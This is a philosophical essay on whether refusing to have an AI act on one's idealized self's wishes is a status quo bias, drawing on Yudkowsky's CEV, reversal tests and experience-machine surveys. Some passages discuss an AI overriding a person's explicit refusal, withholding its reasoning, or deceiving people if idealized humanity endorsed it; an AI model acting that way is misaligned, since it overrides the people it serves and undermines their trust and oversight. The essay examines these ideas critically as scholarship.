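# Is Refusing to Be Idealized a Bias? Status Quo Effects, Experience-Machine Studies and Who May Judge

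## What it is to refuse idealization, and why that might be an error

Idealization is the attempt to work out what a person would want if she knew more, reasoned better and had more time to reflect. Philosophers use it to explain how people can be mistaken about their own good, and some researchers have proposed it as a way of choosing goals for very capable AI systems. Such a goal is called an idealized-value target. An AI with this goal would serve the wishes of a person's idealized self, the hypothetical version of her with these advantages. If those wishes differed from what she now asks for, the AI would normally follow the idealized self's wishes.

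Some people would not want an AI to represent them by treating their idealized selves' wishes as their own. This refusal of idealization comes from the present self, the person as she is now, with her actual beliefs, wants and fears. It could be another mistake of the kind that idealization is meant to correct, or it could be a sound judgement that the builders of an AI ought to respect.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

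Much of the discussion goes back to *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004). Yudkowsky asked what goal engineers should give a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, if they had solved the technical problem of giving it any goal. His answer was the "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV) of humankind. Extrapolation means the same as idealization, and "volition" is his word for what someone wants once her mistakes are corrected.

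In his simplest case, a man called Fred chooses between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and wrongly guesses that it is in box A, so he asks for that box. A helper who knows the diamond is in box B but hands over box A has followed Fred's instruction without helping him. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference article on the proposal, gives a more everyday example. A friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you think she would ask for it if she could see inside the refrigerator.

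CEV applies this reasoning to much larger corrections than the contents of a box. Yudkowsky's definition asks what people would wish if they "knew more" and "thought faster", were closer to the people they wish they were, and had matured further together. The clause about the people they wish they were is the most important. Fred may decide to kill Steve out of hatred, though he gives a respectable reason and believes that hatred never justifies killing. An extrapolated Fred with less hatred would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. The definition also says that the extrapolation itself should proceed as people wish, which Yudkowsky explains as counting only the desires a person would want counted.

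To do this, the AI would model individual minds and estimate what each person would conclude after learning more, thinking for a year, or growing up for another fifty years. It would keep a range of likely answers for each person, then look for wishes that many of these extrapolated people share. It would consider the strength of a preference as well as the number of people who hold it, so a clear, strong preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, confused one held by 60%. Where people's extrapolated wishes diverge, the AI should leave the options open.

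One reason to prefer this to an AI that does what people ask is that requests rest on beliefs, which can be false. In a comment on the forum post *ideal advisor theories and personal cev*, Yudkowsky observes that an accurate model of a person about to drink a glass of bleach will predict that he drinks it, although what he values is water. So it is possible to predict a person's choice without knowing what would help him. *Positive Alignment* (2026) summarises the case for CEV more harshly, saying that people's current wishes are probably confused, biased, ignorant, inconsistent and self-destructive.

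A second reason concerns moral change. Arbital imagines the ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence with their own values and making glorious death in battle its permanent goal. They would have done better to specify a way of improving on their values, and people now have no guarantee of being better placed than the Greeks were. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds a problem that would remain even if everyone were well informed. People form their preferences partly through dealing with AI systems, so a system built to satisfy expressed wishes may succeed by shaping them. That is a good reason not to take requests at face value, but it gives less support to idealization. According to the same paper, it is unclear which of a person's many layers of preference should have authority, and a designer has to settle that before extrapolating.

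### A woman who says no

Suppose Marta spends her savings and most of her free time keeping up the farm where she grew up. An AI system that manages her affairs estimates that an idealized Marta would sell the farm and give most of the money to strangers in greater need. The system explains this to her and offers to arrange the sale. She listens and answers, "Do not act on that for me."

The example simplifies CEV in two ways. It concerns one person, whereas CEV combines the wishes of everyone alive. It also gives Marta an explanation and a chance to object. Yudkowsky thought an AI would harm people by arguing with them or even showing them its reasoning, so under his proposal perhaps no one would ever ask her.

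Marta can accept the estimate that she would want the sale after years of study and reflection, and still deny that this settles what the system may do in her name. Yudkowsky calls such an extrapolation short-distance if the person would readily agree once she heard it explained, medium-distance if she would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious, and long-distance if her present self would find it incomprehensible. Since Marta has heard the explanation and still refuses, her case is at least medium-distance. A refusal like hers cannot, by definition, arise at short distance, and nearly all the examples that make idealization look harmless (the diamond, the lemonade) are short-distance.

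Yudkowsky gives refusals different weight depending on who is doing the extrapolating. Between human beings, he writes, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people extrapolate one another badly and are too fond of interfering for others' good. He does not apply this rule to a superintelligence. A person's immediate decision counts for something in her extrapolated volition, but her later self's predictable horror may outweigh it. He also calls it silly to argue with one's own extrapolated volition, since that means opposing where one would otherwise have ended up, though he denies that a CEV has any moral authority or that anyone must change her opinions to match it. He protects people who want none of this only indirectly. If their extrapolated selves reject the whole arrangement, the system replaces itself with something else or shuts down, so Marta's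 refusal stops it only if her idealized self would also refuse.

### Five grounds for refusing

How much weight Marta's answer deserves depends on why she gives it. She might be acting from habit, fear, ignorance of what idealization involves, attachment to her present values, or distrust of whoever does the idealizing. More knowledge and reflection would not affect all of these in the same way.

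Habit is the easiest to diagnose. Marta may want to keep the farm only because she already has it. Status quo bias is a preference for an option because it is the existing state, beyond what the chooser's own reasons support. Psychologists look for it by describing the same choice with the other option as the existing state. If Marta would never have considered buying a farm had she inherited money instead of land, habit probably explains part of her preference. Reflection ought to weaken it. Arbital lists greater self-knowledge, with some increase in self-control, as one of the three directions of extrapolation, alongside knowing more facts and considering more arguments. An idealized Marta would therefore notice her attachment to the familiar and, if the procedure worked as described, could set it aside.

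Fear is a more mixed case. Marta may dread turning into someone she would not recognise, and part of that dread rests on a misunderstanding, because idealization changes a model of her, not her own mind. Her life changes only if someone acts on the result. Knowledge would correct the misunderstanding, but it would not remove fear of a real danger, and an informed Marta might find more to fear. Yudkowsky argues that something about the far future will horrify people alive today however well things go, much as the America of 2000 would have horrified Americans in 1800, including many abolitionists. If he is right, Marta's horror at an idealized wish is weak evidence that the wish is bad, but it is not a sign of progress either.

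More knowledge would by definition remove Marta's ignorance, but she may still refuse, because some of what she would learn counts against idealization. *Position* (2026), which proposes fixed requirements of honesty and lawfulness for AI, points out that CEV recognises no standard beyond what idealized humanity would want. An AI following CEV would deceive people if it concluded that idealized humanity endorsed some benevolent deception. If Marta had first refused out of vague unease, learning this might give her a reason to refuse.

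There are also people who value not knowing. Participants in the forum discussion *Extrapolating an Obscurantist's Volition* consider a woman with cancer who believes nobody can ever establish whether homeopathy works, and so treats its chances as even. Conventional treatment would give her a 10% chance of survival and homeopathy 0.1%. She wants to live, so it seems she would choose conventional treatment if she were better informed. But her wish to decide as if the odds were even might be strong enough to survive the extrapolation, since people have died for their beliefs. Another participant thinks the definition of CEV already protects her. The extrapolation must go as she wishes, so if she does not want her desires to change in any way, she has no personal CEV. Yudkowsky is less generous to stubbornness. If Fred will not even consider that the diamond is in box B, and would still be indignant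 on finding box A empty, Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition "muddled", and muddled wishes carry less weight. Much would depend on whether the woman stood by her choice as the homeopathy failed.

A person can be attached to their present values without holding any false belief. Marta may care about this farm and the family that worked it, and have no general wish to promote whatever she would care about after enough reflection. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) objects to CEV on related grounds. It rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden goal that an AI could help to uncover, and holds that people have the "thick and particularistic" morality of their own culture, made up of specific, local commitments. Marta could learn the facts about farms or distant poverty without finding that her loyalty is mistaken. Reflection could weaken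 her loyalty or make her more certain of it.

The defender of idealization can reply that people have been sincerely attached to dreadful things. Yudkowsky cites slavery, which seemed normal and harmless to many who lived with it, and he suspects that some common practice of today will look as bad. But he also uses present values to decide which changes of mind count. In his comment on *ideal advisor theories and personal cev*, he says that a version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin a splendid idea, and that he does not want this to count as a reason for giving him any. He leans towards having his current values judge his possible future experiences. Marta could say the same of the years of reflection that would turn her against the farm, and her opponent would then have to explain how reflection differs from heroin. There are plausible explanations, such as that reflection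 works through reasons, but her opponent cannot derive them merely from the fact that she would change her mind.

Unlike the other four, distrust is directed at someone else. Marta's only evidence that an idealized Marta would sell is the system's output. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that if the norms built into an AI coerce its users, the primary coercer is the person or organisation that defined those norms, and the AI is only the means. The paper claims only that such coercion is possible in principle; whether it occurs depends on background conditions. A sensible Marta would ask about those conditions, including who built the model of her, who gains from the sale and who checked the result. Yudkowsky concedes that a label guarantees nothing, since one could give the name "volition-extrapolating dynamic" to something that only pictured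 Fred as a potted plant and interpreted the waving of his leaves. He would not trust any design until he saw that it worked, and Arbital describes CEV as far too difficult to be the goal of anyone's first advanced AI.

Marta's distrust is not an error if the process is unsound, because a better-informed Marta would share it. If the process is sound, more knowledge would remove her distrust. Yudkowsky considers adding a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the outcome before the AI acted and answer only yes or no. Arbital returns to the example of the Greeks to illustrate the drawback of such checks. If the Greeks had inspected the future that their improved selves wanted, its lack of glorious deaths in battle would have appalled them, and they might have cancelled it. But if they hadn't looked, a fault in the machinery could have destroyed them.

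### The bias argument

Marta may not know which of these grounds moves her, and several may be at work together. Anyone who wants to dismiss her refusal will look to habit, fear and ignorance, and can argue as follows:

1. Habit, fear or ignorance causes Marta's refusal.
2. That cause is an error by her own standards.
3. Idealization removes the error.
4. Her idealized self would therefore accept idealization.
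5. So her refusal carries no weight of its own.

The argument is appealing because of its analogy with Fred and the diamond. Once the helper knows why Fred asked for box A, his request is no longer a reason to give him that box. The argument treats "do not act on that for me" as the same kind of request.

Each step can fail even if the others hold. Step 1 is a psychological claim, and it is false of Marta if attachment or distrust explains her answer, even if many other people refuse from habit. Step 2 depends on her standards, because she might approve, after thinking it over, of staying close to what she knows when a decision is hard to undo. Step 3 assumes that the procedure works, but it could leave the bias in place or replace it with another. Step 4 fails if Marta has a second reason for refusing that is sufficient on its own. For example, she might lose her fear of the sale and still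 decline it out of loyalty to the farm.

Step 5 moves from what an idealized Marta would accept to what others may do to the actual Marta. A critic could accept the earlier steps and still hold that other people must respect an adult's refusal even when it is mistaken, as doctors often must when a patient refuses treatment. Marta can also object that the step is circular, because it makes her idealized self the judge of whether she was right to refuse that self's authority.

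## How a preference for things as they are is shown to be biased

We can't tell from Marta's answer alone whether it comes from habit, because she might have chosen the farm from any starting point. Experiments can separate these two explanations by changing only which option is the status quo.

### Changing only the label

The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser ran the first controlled experiments of this kind, reported in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988). They gave people imaginary decisions in several versions. A neutral version listed the options, while each of the others presented one option as the existing state and the rest as changes from it. In one question, a national commission had to divide its budget between making cars safer and making highways safer. Readers of the neutral version chose among four divisions, such as 70% for cars and 30% for highways,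 or half for each. Other readers were told that the commission already spent 70% on cars, and chose between keeping that budget and moving 10, 20 or 40 percentage points to highways. Both versions offered the same four budgets, so presenting one as the existing budget should not matter to anyone who cares only about road safety.

But in the questions with four options, people chose 17 of the 24 options most often when the option was the existing state, less often in the neutral version, and least often when a different option was the existing state. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the questions because the original study had been very influential and they knew of no direct replication. They also concluded that the study was too likely to miss real effects. They cautiously estimated that its tests had, on average, a 57% chance of detecting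 effects as large as those the study reported. In the replication, 311 American workers from an online platform answered two of the questions, and a year later 316 more answered all four.

The table shows the second round. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds of choosing an option were twice as high when it was the existing state as when it was an alternative.

| Decision | Odds ratio | Support for the bias |
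|---|---|---|
| Road-safety budget | at least 2.78 for every option | strong |
| College job offers | 1.81 to 4.88 | good |
| Investment portfolio | 1.66 to 3.15 | good overall, but some differences not significant |
| Colour of a new wagon | 3.11 for red, 2.33 for tan, no significant effect for the other two | weak |

The wagon question is the one that clearly failed to replicate. In 1988 every colour had shown the effect, but in the replication no colour showed it consistently across the two rounds. Xiao and colleagues suggest several explanations, which they could not test. Changing the colour takes only a word to the dealer, the buyer knows exactly what she will get, and most people know which colours they like. The buyer in the story had also accepted the existing colour only two days earlier, when the dealer had no other. Xiao and colleagues therefore advise against calling the bias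 pervasive.

If these explanations are right, the bias should be strongest where a change seems to involve losses, its results are uncertain and people have no settled preference. Idealization fits that description much better than the colour of a wagon does. But possible losses and uncertainty are also good reasons for caution, so in Marta's situation it would be hard to tell a biased person from a careful one.

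The replication tested a label, whereas Marta has a real history with her farm, so surveys of people's actual arrangements come closer to her case. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes one from California, where some electricity customers had much more reliable service than others. Of those with reliable service, 60.2% preferred to keep it, and 5.7% preferred the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3% preferred to keep it, and 5.8% wanted the reliable kind. The two groups are unlikely to have started with such opposite tastes, although some households may have arranged their lives around the service they had.

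People can favour the existing state without having chosen or owned anything. Smiley and Fisher (2022) found that people rated a technology higher when told that it predated their own birth. This suggests that people treat whatever existed when they were born as normal, although one could defend the ratings because an older technology has had more time to reveal its dangers. No one alive was born into a world where machines act on idealized wishes, so some of today's unease about idealization may be unease about novelty, which people born into such a world would not feel.

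These results all describe groups, so they are limited evidence about any one person. Suppose a quarter of people choose an option when a different one is the existing state. An odds ratio of 2.78 would raise that share to about 48% when the option is itself the existing state. If being the existing state never puts anyone off an option, roughly half of the people who keep it would have chosen it anyway. An experimenter could therefore be certain that the bias exists and still be unable to tell whether Marta has it.

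### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord wanted a way to examine cases where people judge one outcome to be better than another because it already exists. Their main example was opposition to making people more intelligent by safe medical means. They do not count every attachment to the existing state as a bias. In a well-known experiment, students received either a mug or a large chocolate bar at random and could then swap. About 90% kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord accept that the students may have grown fond of their gifts, and that acting on such fondness need not be irrational.

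The reversal test has these steps:

1. Someone judges that raising a quantity, such as human intelligence, would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask her whether lowering it would be good.
3. If she thinks lowering it would be bad too, she has to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side.
4. If she has no good explanation, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

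The reasoning behind step 3 is that only a few of a quantity's possible values are local optima, meaning values from which a small move in either direction makes things worse, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of them. Bostrom and Ord point to the US President's Council on Bioethics, which worried that much longer lives might lose some of their worth but also said that it would not wish for shorter ones. The Council therefore needed to give a reason for thinking that people now die at about the right age.

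Sometimes there is a good reason to prefer things as they are. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and clothes, buildings and vehicles would no longer fit. A person can also escape the charge of bias by welcoming the opposite change. The philosopher Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement because it gives parents too much control over their children, and he seems to think parents already have too much.

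Now suppose Marta's AI system offers her a report on the farm's finances and on what the proceeds of a sale could do for strangers, and she declines to read it. If she wouldn't want to know less about these subjects either, she should explain why the amount she knows now is the right one. She has a fair answer if the report would take several evenings to read. People usually stop looking things up when further effort no longer seems worthwhile, so the amount they know is not a coincidence. But that answer fails if the system can give her the main points in two minutes. She may have another, such as that the news would distress her and change nothing, but it is still reasonable to ask her for one.

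Marta's refusal of idealization involves a different quantity, namely how well informed a version of her the system obeys. She does not want it to obey a better-informed version, but she would also object if it obeyed the Marta of nineteen, who knew less about farming and about herself. Because she rejects a change in either direction, her preference for the present setting looks suspicious. Yet she can easily explain it, since only at that setting is the person giving the instructions the one who owns the farm and has to live with the result. Similarly, a voter who will not let a wiser or a more foolish neighbour cast her ballot refuses because she believes the vote is hers, not because she thinks she has exactly the right amount of wisdom.

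A defender of idealization would reply that the idealized Marta is Marta with her mistakes corrected, not a neighbour. This may be right, but the reversal test cannot establish it, because the test concerns how good the consequences would be. Bostrom and Ord explicitly leave open whether other moral considerations, such as a person's rights, limit what anyone may do to bring about those consequences.

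### A double reversal worked through

Bostrom and Ord add a second test for people who answer the first by pointing to the burdens or dangers of change. They imagine that a chemical gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, but a safe gene therapy permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up the loss. Surely people should use the therapy. Many years later the chemical is about to disappear, and if nobody does anything, everyone will become more intelligent than before the accident. Bostrom and Ord ask whether people should then poison the water to keep their intelligence from rising.

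That would be absurd, but leaving the water alone has the same result as using the therapy would have had if there had never been any poison. Anyone who accepts higher intelligence when the poison vanishes should therefore accept it from the therapy in the case without poison, unless she can point to a difference in the consequences. The story separates two meanings of "keeping things as they are", holding intelligence at its present level and not interfering, because a person cannot do both once the poison starts to vanish.

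To build the same test for Marta, suppose she must take a medicine for two years. It will dull her memory and make her impatient, so her requests to the system will become rash. She might order the same feed twice, or tell the system to sell the herd after one bad morning. Before she starts, she can authorise the system to act on what she would ask for with her ordinary memory and patience. Most people in her position would probably agree to this. This modest form of idealization is meant to keep her instructions as good as they were before.

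After two years she stops taking the medicine and her mind recovers. The system keeps making the same adjustments, so it now acts on what she would want if she had a better memory and more patience than she has ever had. If she does nothing, the system will permanently idealize her slightly. Should she switch the adjustments off?

If she would leave the adjustments on, she will find it hard to explain why she would have refused them had she never been ill. She cannot simply cite drawbacks or risks, because she has already weighed those of living with such a system and found them acceptable. Her refusal would then look like a preference for whatever was already in place.

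But she might well switch them off. She could say that she needed a substitute for her own judgement only while she was ill, much as someone might take back control of her bank account after recovering. She would then be rejecting idealization both when it would be a change and when it is the default. That is some evidence that habit does not explain her refusal, at least for mild idealization.

The answer would probably be different if the remedy had improved Marta herself. Suppose a treatment had permanently strengthened her memory and patience. She could then return to her old level only by damaging her mind, and she would hardly want that. This case closely resembles the poisoned water. Someone who says she does not want to think more clearly is therefore open to the charge of bias, but even if she does want to, it does not follow that she must let a system act on a model of her clearer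 thoughts. These claims about how people would answer are guesses, and a survey could prove them wrong.

### Costs and risks

The most familiar argument for keeping things as they are is that change has transition costs. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the United States switching to the metric system, which might not be worth those costs even though metric units are better. They reply that people tend to exaggerate transition costs, and that these arise only once, while the benefits of greater intelligence would be permanent.

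That answer is less convincing when applied to idealization. Gene therapy changes people along with their circumstances, so they can enjoy whatever the change makes possible. An idealized-value target changes what the system aims at but does not change Marta herself. If the system sells the farm, she will live in circumstances that suit someone with more knowledge and different attachments, and she may miss the farm every day. This loss does not end when the transition is over. A considerate idealized Marta could ask only for things that the actual Marta could live with happily, but her wishes would then stay closer to Marta's own, and idealization would make less difference.

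Bostrom and Ord argue that uncertainty about the risks of a change favours the existing state only if the expected losses are greater than the expected gains. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or humour, so it would have missed many of the possible gains. The example illustrates how ignorance can hide benefits, although these are benefits that modern humans appreciate.

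Marta has a stronger argument, which is that some decisions are permanent. If she refuses today, she can still agree next year, but if the system sells the farm, she may never get it back. Waiting keeps both options open, which has value even if the expected gains and losses are equal. The medicine story leaves out permanence, since she could switch the adjustments off at any time. But the argument supports delay more than refusal, and it doesn't apply to an idealized wish that she could easily reverse.

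Janhonen (2023), in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, objects to Bostrom and Ord's very attempt to cancel the bias, arguing that inborn inclinations probably have some lasting adaptive value even when people cannot give reasons for them. Bostrom and Ord had already considered an evolutionary defence. They accept it for the size of the heart relative to the body, but they point out that evolution favours reproduction, which is different from living well, and that modern conditions differ greatly from ancestral ones. Our ancestors never faced an AI that acts on a model of someone's improved mind. Instinctive caution about such an AI may still be useful, but the evolutionary origin of that caution is weak evidence that it is.

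### Loyalty to what exists

All of these replies treat the existing state as valuable for some further reason, such as avoiding a loss. The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that existence itself could matter. His *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something of greater value could replace it. People can value a thing as the particular thing it is, and also because of its special relation to them. Either way, they don't see it only as an amount of value that they could exchange for a larger one.

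Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, illustrates the idea with the biblical story of Job. God lets Satan destroy Job's family and later gives Job ten more children. The new children do not make up for the dead ones, however good they are. Nebel contrasts this with cases in which the existing state seems to deserve no loyalty. If a genie offered to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road at no cost or danger to anyone, many people would say that the British already driving on the left was no reason to keep doing so.

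If Cohen is right, some people who oppose a change in both directions can answer the reversal test without believing that the present level is the best possible, because they have a reason to oppose any change that would damage something valuable that already exists. Nebel says this defends them only partly, because the reasons for change may be stronger. He also warns that people can use the argument to excuse a bias they would have anyway, and says it gives no reason to preserve injustice or harm.

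Nebel uses "bias" for any tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo, so a person can be biased in his sense and fully rational. He also doubts that idealization would remove the bias. Experimenters find it even where people seem to know as much about the alternatives as about the existing option, so more information would correct little. A theorist could stipulate that an idealized person ignores which option exists, but that assumes without argument that existence is irrelevant. The claim that an idealized Marta would lose her attachment to the familiar is therefore either a prediction, which might be false, or a rule the designer has added.

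Marta's loyalty applies most naturally to the farm, which exists, has value and has a special relation to her. If Cohen's view is correct, this loyalty gives her a reason to keep the farm, and her well-informed, idealized self would recognise that reason and should give it proper weight. Even an idealized Marta who only wanted to produce as much value as possible might do so. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that such a person can explain many of Cohen's examples by counting a thing's history as part of its value. So loyalty to the farm does not yet give Marta a reason to refuse idealization.

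To refuse idealization on these grounds, Marta would have to be loyal to her own values as well as to the farm. Nebel offers some support for this. He describes Erin, who wanted to be a dancer, failed, and trained herself to prefer painting. If she found out that she could succeed as a dancer after all, she might lose something valuable she already has by returning to dance, namely her conception of herself as a painter. Nebel thinks this may be a very weak reason not to return. He also allows that people perhaps have some reason to accept their values as given, but adds that people can be too disposed to accept what is given.

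It is difficult to go further, because loyalty of the kind Cohen describes is owed to things that have value, and idealization is partly meant to establish whether Marta's present values are good ones. She cannot refuse it by assuming that they are. She might reply that she is loyal to her values because they are hers, however they compare with other values. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, consider a similar argument that people may favour human nature because it is their own, just as they may favour their families.

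The comparison with families is only partly convincing. A woman can love her brother while admitting that other people's brothers are kinder. It is harder for her to believe that cruelty to animals is harmless while admitting that a better-informed judge would disagree, because believing something means thinking it is correct. Personal attachments are more like love for a brother. Marta can love this farm without believing that everyone should, or that it is better than other farms. Loyalty can therefore justify keeping her attachments to particular people and places, but it does little to justify keeping her general opinions about right and wrong.

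Loyalty to present values may even require change. Danaher's *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement* argues that people may need biomedical enhancement to keep their current values. Marta may have to learn a lot about soil, debt and inheritance law if she wants the farm to survive. She could accept an idealization that added this knowledge and left her attachments alone. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) finds no general objection to enhancement in Cohen's view, though that view may limit how people should pursue it.

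### Many changes at once

The reversal test applies to a single quantity that can go up or down. Yudkowsky's version of idealization changes several quantities at once, including how much people know and how far they have matured together. Clarke (2016) argues that even when only one quantity changes, the test is useful in fewer circumstances than its inventors recognised.

The test can still work when several things change at once, provided each change is small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that slightly more knowledge is worth +3 to Marta and slightly less attachment to the farm is worth −5, so the package is worth −2. The opposite package, slightly less knowledge and slightly more attachment, should then be worth about +2. If she rejects both, she still has to explain why. But the result would not support idealization, because the package she ought to welcome is the opposite one.

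With large changes the numbers need not balance in this way. Great learning might be worth +20 to her and losing all feeling for the farm −60, for a total of −40. Losing most of what she knows might be worth −50 and becoming still more attached to the farm +10, which also totals −40. She can consistently reject both packages without being biased. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that the test is less conclusive when a change is very large, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum. Fifty more years of growing up, one of Yudkowsky's examples, is a very large change.

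Marta could test each part separately. The challenge to her is fair when it concerns knowledge, as it was with the report on the farm. When it concerns growing up with other people, she might say that people already shape one another's values too much and that she would welcome less of it. She would then pass the test in the same way as Sandel. But her verdicts on the parts don't settle her verdict on the whole, because more knowledge could be good for her while she keeps her attachments and bad for her once they are gone.

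Reversed framing, which Samuelson and Zeckhauser used, avoids this problem because it needs no scale. The EA Forum's reference page *Reversal test* distinguishes this framing from Bostrom and Ord's test and notes that philosophers have applied it to the experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user whatever experiences she likes. In Marta's case, we would ask whether she would give up an idealizing system if she had always lived with one. If she would keep it, her present refusal may depend on her starting point. But with that past, she might have sold the farm decades ago and made a life elsewhere, and she could have good reasons to keep the system that don't apply to the actual Marta.

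## Experience-machine experiments with the starting point reversed

Robert Nozick introduced the experience machine in 1974. Its user would float in a tank while scientists stimulated her brain to make her believe she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick asked whether people should plug in, and he expected most to refuse. Researchers have since reversed the starting point, asking whether people would leave such a machine if they were already inside it. As with idealization, the question is whether people object to the option itself or only to the change.

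### Entering and leaving

Nozick used the machine to argue against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it. A hedonist should plug in, since the machine offers more pleasure than real life. If most people would refuse, they seem to care about something besides pleasure, and Nozick thought this was contact with reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, namely that reality matters to so many people because it is in fact valuable. But everyone who answers Nozick's question believes they already live in reality, so a bias towards the status quo would produce the same refusal whether or not reality is valuable.

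In his 1989 version, Nozick tried to rule out reasons for refusing that had nothing to do with the value of reality. Friendly beings from another galaxy supply the machines, and other people can use them too, so nobody has to stay outside to help others. Users forget having entered, so knowing that their pleasures are artificial cannot spoil the experience.

Adam Kolber reversed the story in 1994. He asked whether you would get off a machine you were already connected to, if leaving would put you in contact with reality but make you lose a great deal of pleasure. Someone who refuses to enter because reality matters more to her than pleasure should choose to leave. If she would stay wherever she started, her refusal to enter was not evidence that she puts reality first.

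In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers (2013) tells a longer story of this kind. At a conference, someone informs you that your whole life has taken place in a machine. You take a pill to visit reality, which resembles the life you know but is slightly duller. Nearly all your friends and relatives are in machines or do not exist. Your father is there, but after a few conversations you realise that he isn't the man you knew. You can take another pill to return to your old life and forget the visit. Weijers writes that far more people choose the machine in this story than in Nozick's, but this is his impression from presenting both, not a survey result.

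The story also shows why it is hard to reverse only the starting point. A person who enters Nozick's machine gives up contact with the real people she loves, while a person who leaves the machine in Weijers's story gives up the only friends and family she has ever known, even if they were simulations. In either case, a preference for staying could be a bias towards the existing state or an attachment to her companions.

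### De Brigard's four versions

In a study published in 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard gave American undergraduates who had never studied philosophy a reversed version of the experience-machine story. The blog post *a response to experience machine* (2022) reproduces some of his wording. In the story, an official tells the student that they were connected to a machine by mistake, in place of someone else, and can either stay or return to real life. Students who stay will forget the conversation.

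Each of the three main versions went to 24 students and described real life differently. The Chronicle of Higher Education gives their results. De Brigard also tried a version that described the student's real life only as completely unlike the life she had experienced so far. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2013) reports that 59% favoured the machine in that version. No whole number of students out of 24 rounds to 59%, so the group must have been a different size.

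| What students learned about real life | Chose reality | Stayed in the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 46% |
| They were in a maximum-security prison | 13% | 87% |
| They were multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% | 50% |
| It was completely unlike their life so far | 41% | 59% |

The 13% who chose reality were three of 24 students, in a version where reality meant a prison cell. Someone with no status quo bias who cared a great deal about reality might still prefer a pleasant illusion to that. The figure therefore reflects both the starting point and a dreadful alternative, and nobody can separate their effects using this version alone. Yet writers often repeat it as if it resulted only from reversing Nozick's question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, contrasts it with the large majority who refuse to enter the machine, and attributes the difference to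 status quo bias without mentioning the prison.

The version with no information about real life gives a fairer comparison. In that version, 13 of 24 students (54%) chose reality. That is well below the 84% who refused to enter Nozick's machine in a later survey by Weijers, but with so few students the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 72%. Adding a sentence about how different real life would be seems to have made leaving less attractive, as De Brigard expected, but the difference between 54% and 41% could easily be chance in groups of this size.

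The Monaco result is more surprising because half of those students stayed where they were, even though they could have had both reality and great wealth. Neither a love of pleasure nor a love of reality explains this very well. De Brigard proposed that people value the life they have been living, whether or not it is virtual. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds that risk aversion may also influence such choices. For example, a student who has never painted might reasonably doubt that she would enjoy being a famous artist in a town full of strangers.

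### Separating the starting point from the wording

In De Brigard's reversal, people start out in the machine, so any status quo bias favours staying there. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017) points out that the reversal therefore changes the direction of the bias without removing it. It can show that the starting point affects people's choices, but not what they would choose without one.

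Weijers tried to write a scenario with no single status quo. A stranger called Boris discovers that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, without ever noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and nearly all his least enjoyable ones in reality. He must now choose one or the other for the rest of his life, and he will not remember choosing. Participants decide which would be best for Boris himself, ignoring effects on his family, friends or society.

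In August 2012 Weijers gave first-year philosophy and marketing students one of seven stories each. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original, 66 (84%) preferred reality. Of the 77 who read about Boris's divided life, about 55% chose the machine for him. The share choosing the machine was 39 percentage points higher for Boris's story, but that story differs from Nozick's in several ways, so status quo bias need not explain all of the difference.

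Weijers used two intermediate stories to find out how much each departure contributed. One keeps the choice personal but removes distractions from Nozick's wording. The other uses the cleaner wording and asks about a stranger who has received an offer to enter a machine, without saying that he has already spent half his life in one. In slides for a talk, Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, divides the whole difference as follows:

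- Cleaner wording raised the share choosing the machine by 16 points.
- Choosing for a stranger raised it by another 12.
- Giving the stranger a life already divided between machine and reality raised it by a further 12.

These figures appear to come from an earlier survey that Weijers carried out in 2011. In it, 75 of 124 students (60%) chose the machine for the stranger with the divided life, and 45 of 93 (48%) chose it for the stranger without one. Weijers reports a one-tailed p-value of 0.051, so if the starting point had no effect, a difference at least this large in the expected direction would occur about 5% of the time. His slides give a p-value of 0.025 for what seems to be the same comparison. Even if the lower value is correct, the estimate is imprecise. With this many students, the true effect could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to about 25 percentage points.

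In 2012 the effect of the divided life seems to have disappeared (p = 0.457). If the groups were of similar size, that p-value would mean a difference of only a point or two. Cleaner wording (p = 0.008) and choosing for a stranger (p = 0.015) again made a clear difference.

Weijers mentions only one relevant change between the two years. In the 2011 stories, people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, whereas in the 2012 stories they only felt as if they did. This might have affected how attractive the machine seemed, but the change applied to both stories about the stranger, so it does not obviously explain why his divided life stopped mattering. Chance is at least as likely an explanation.

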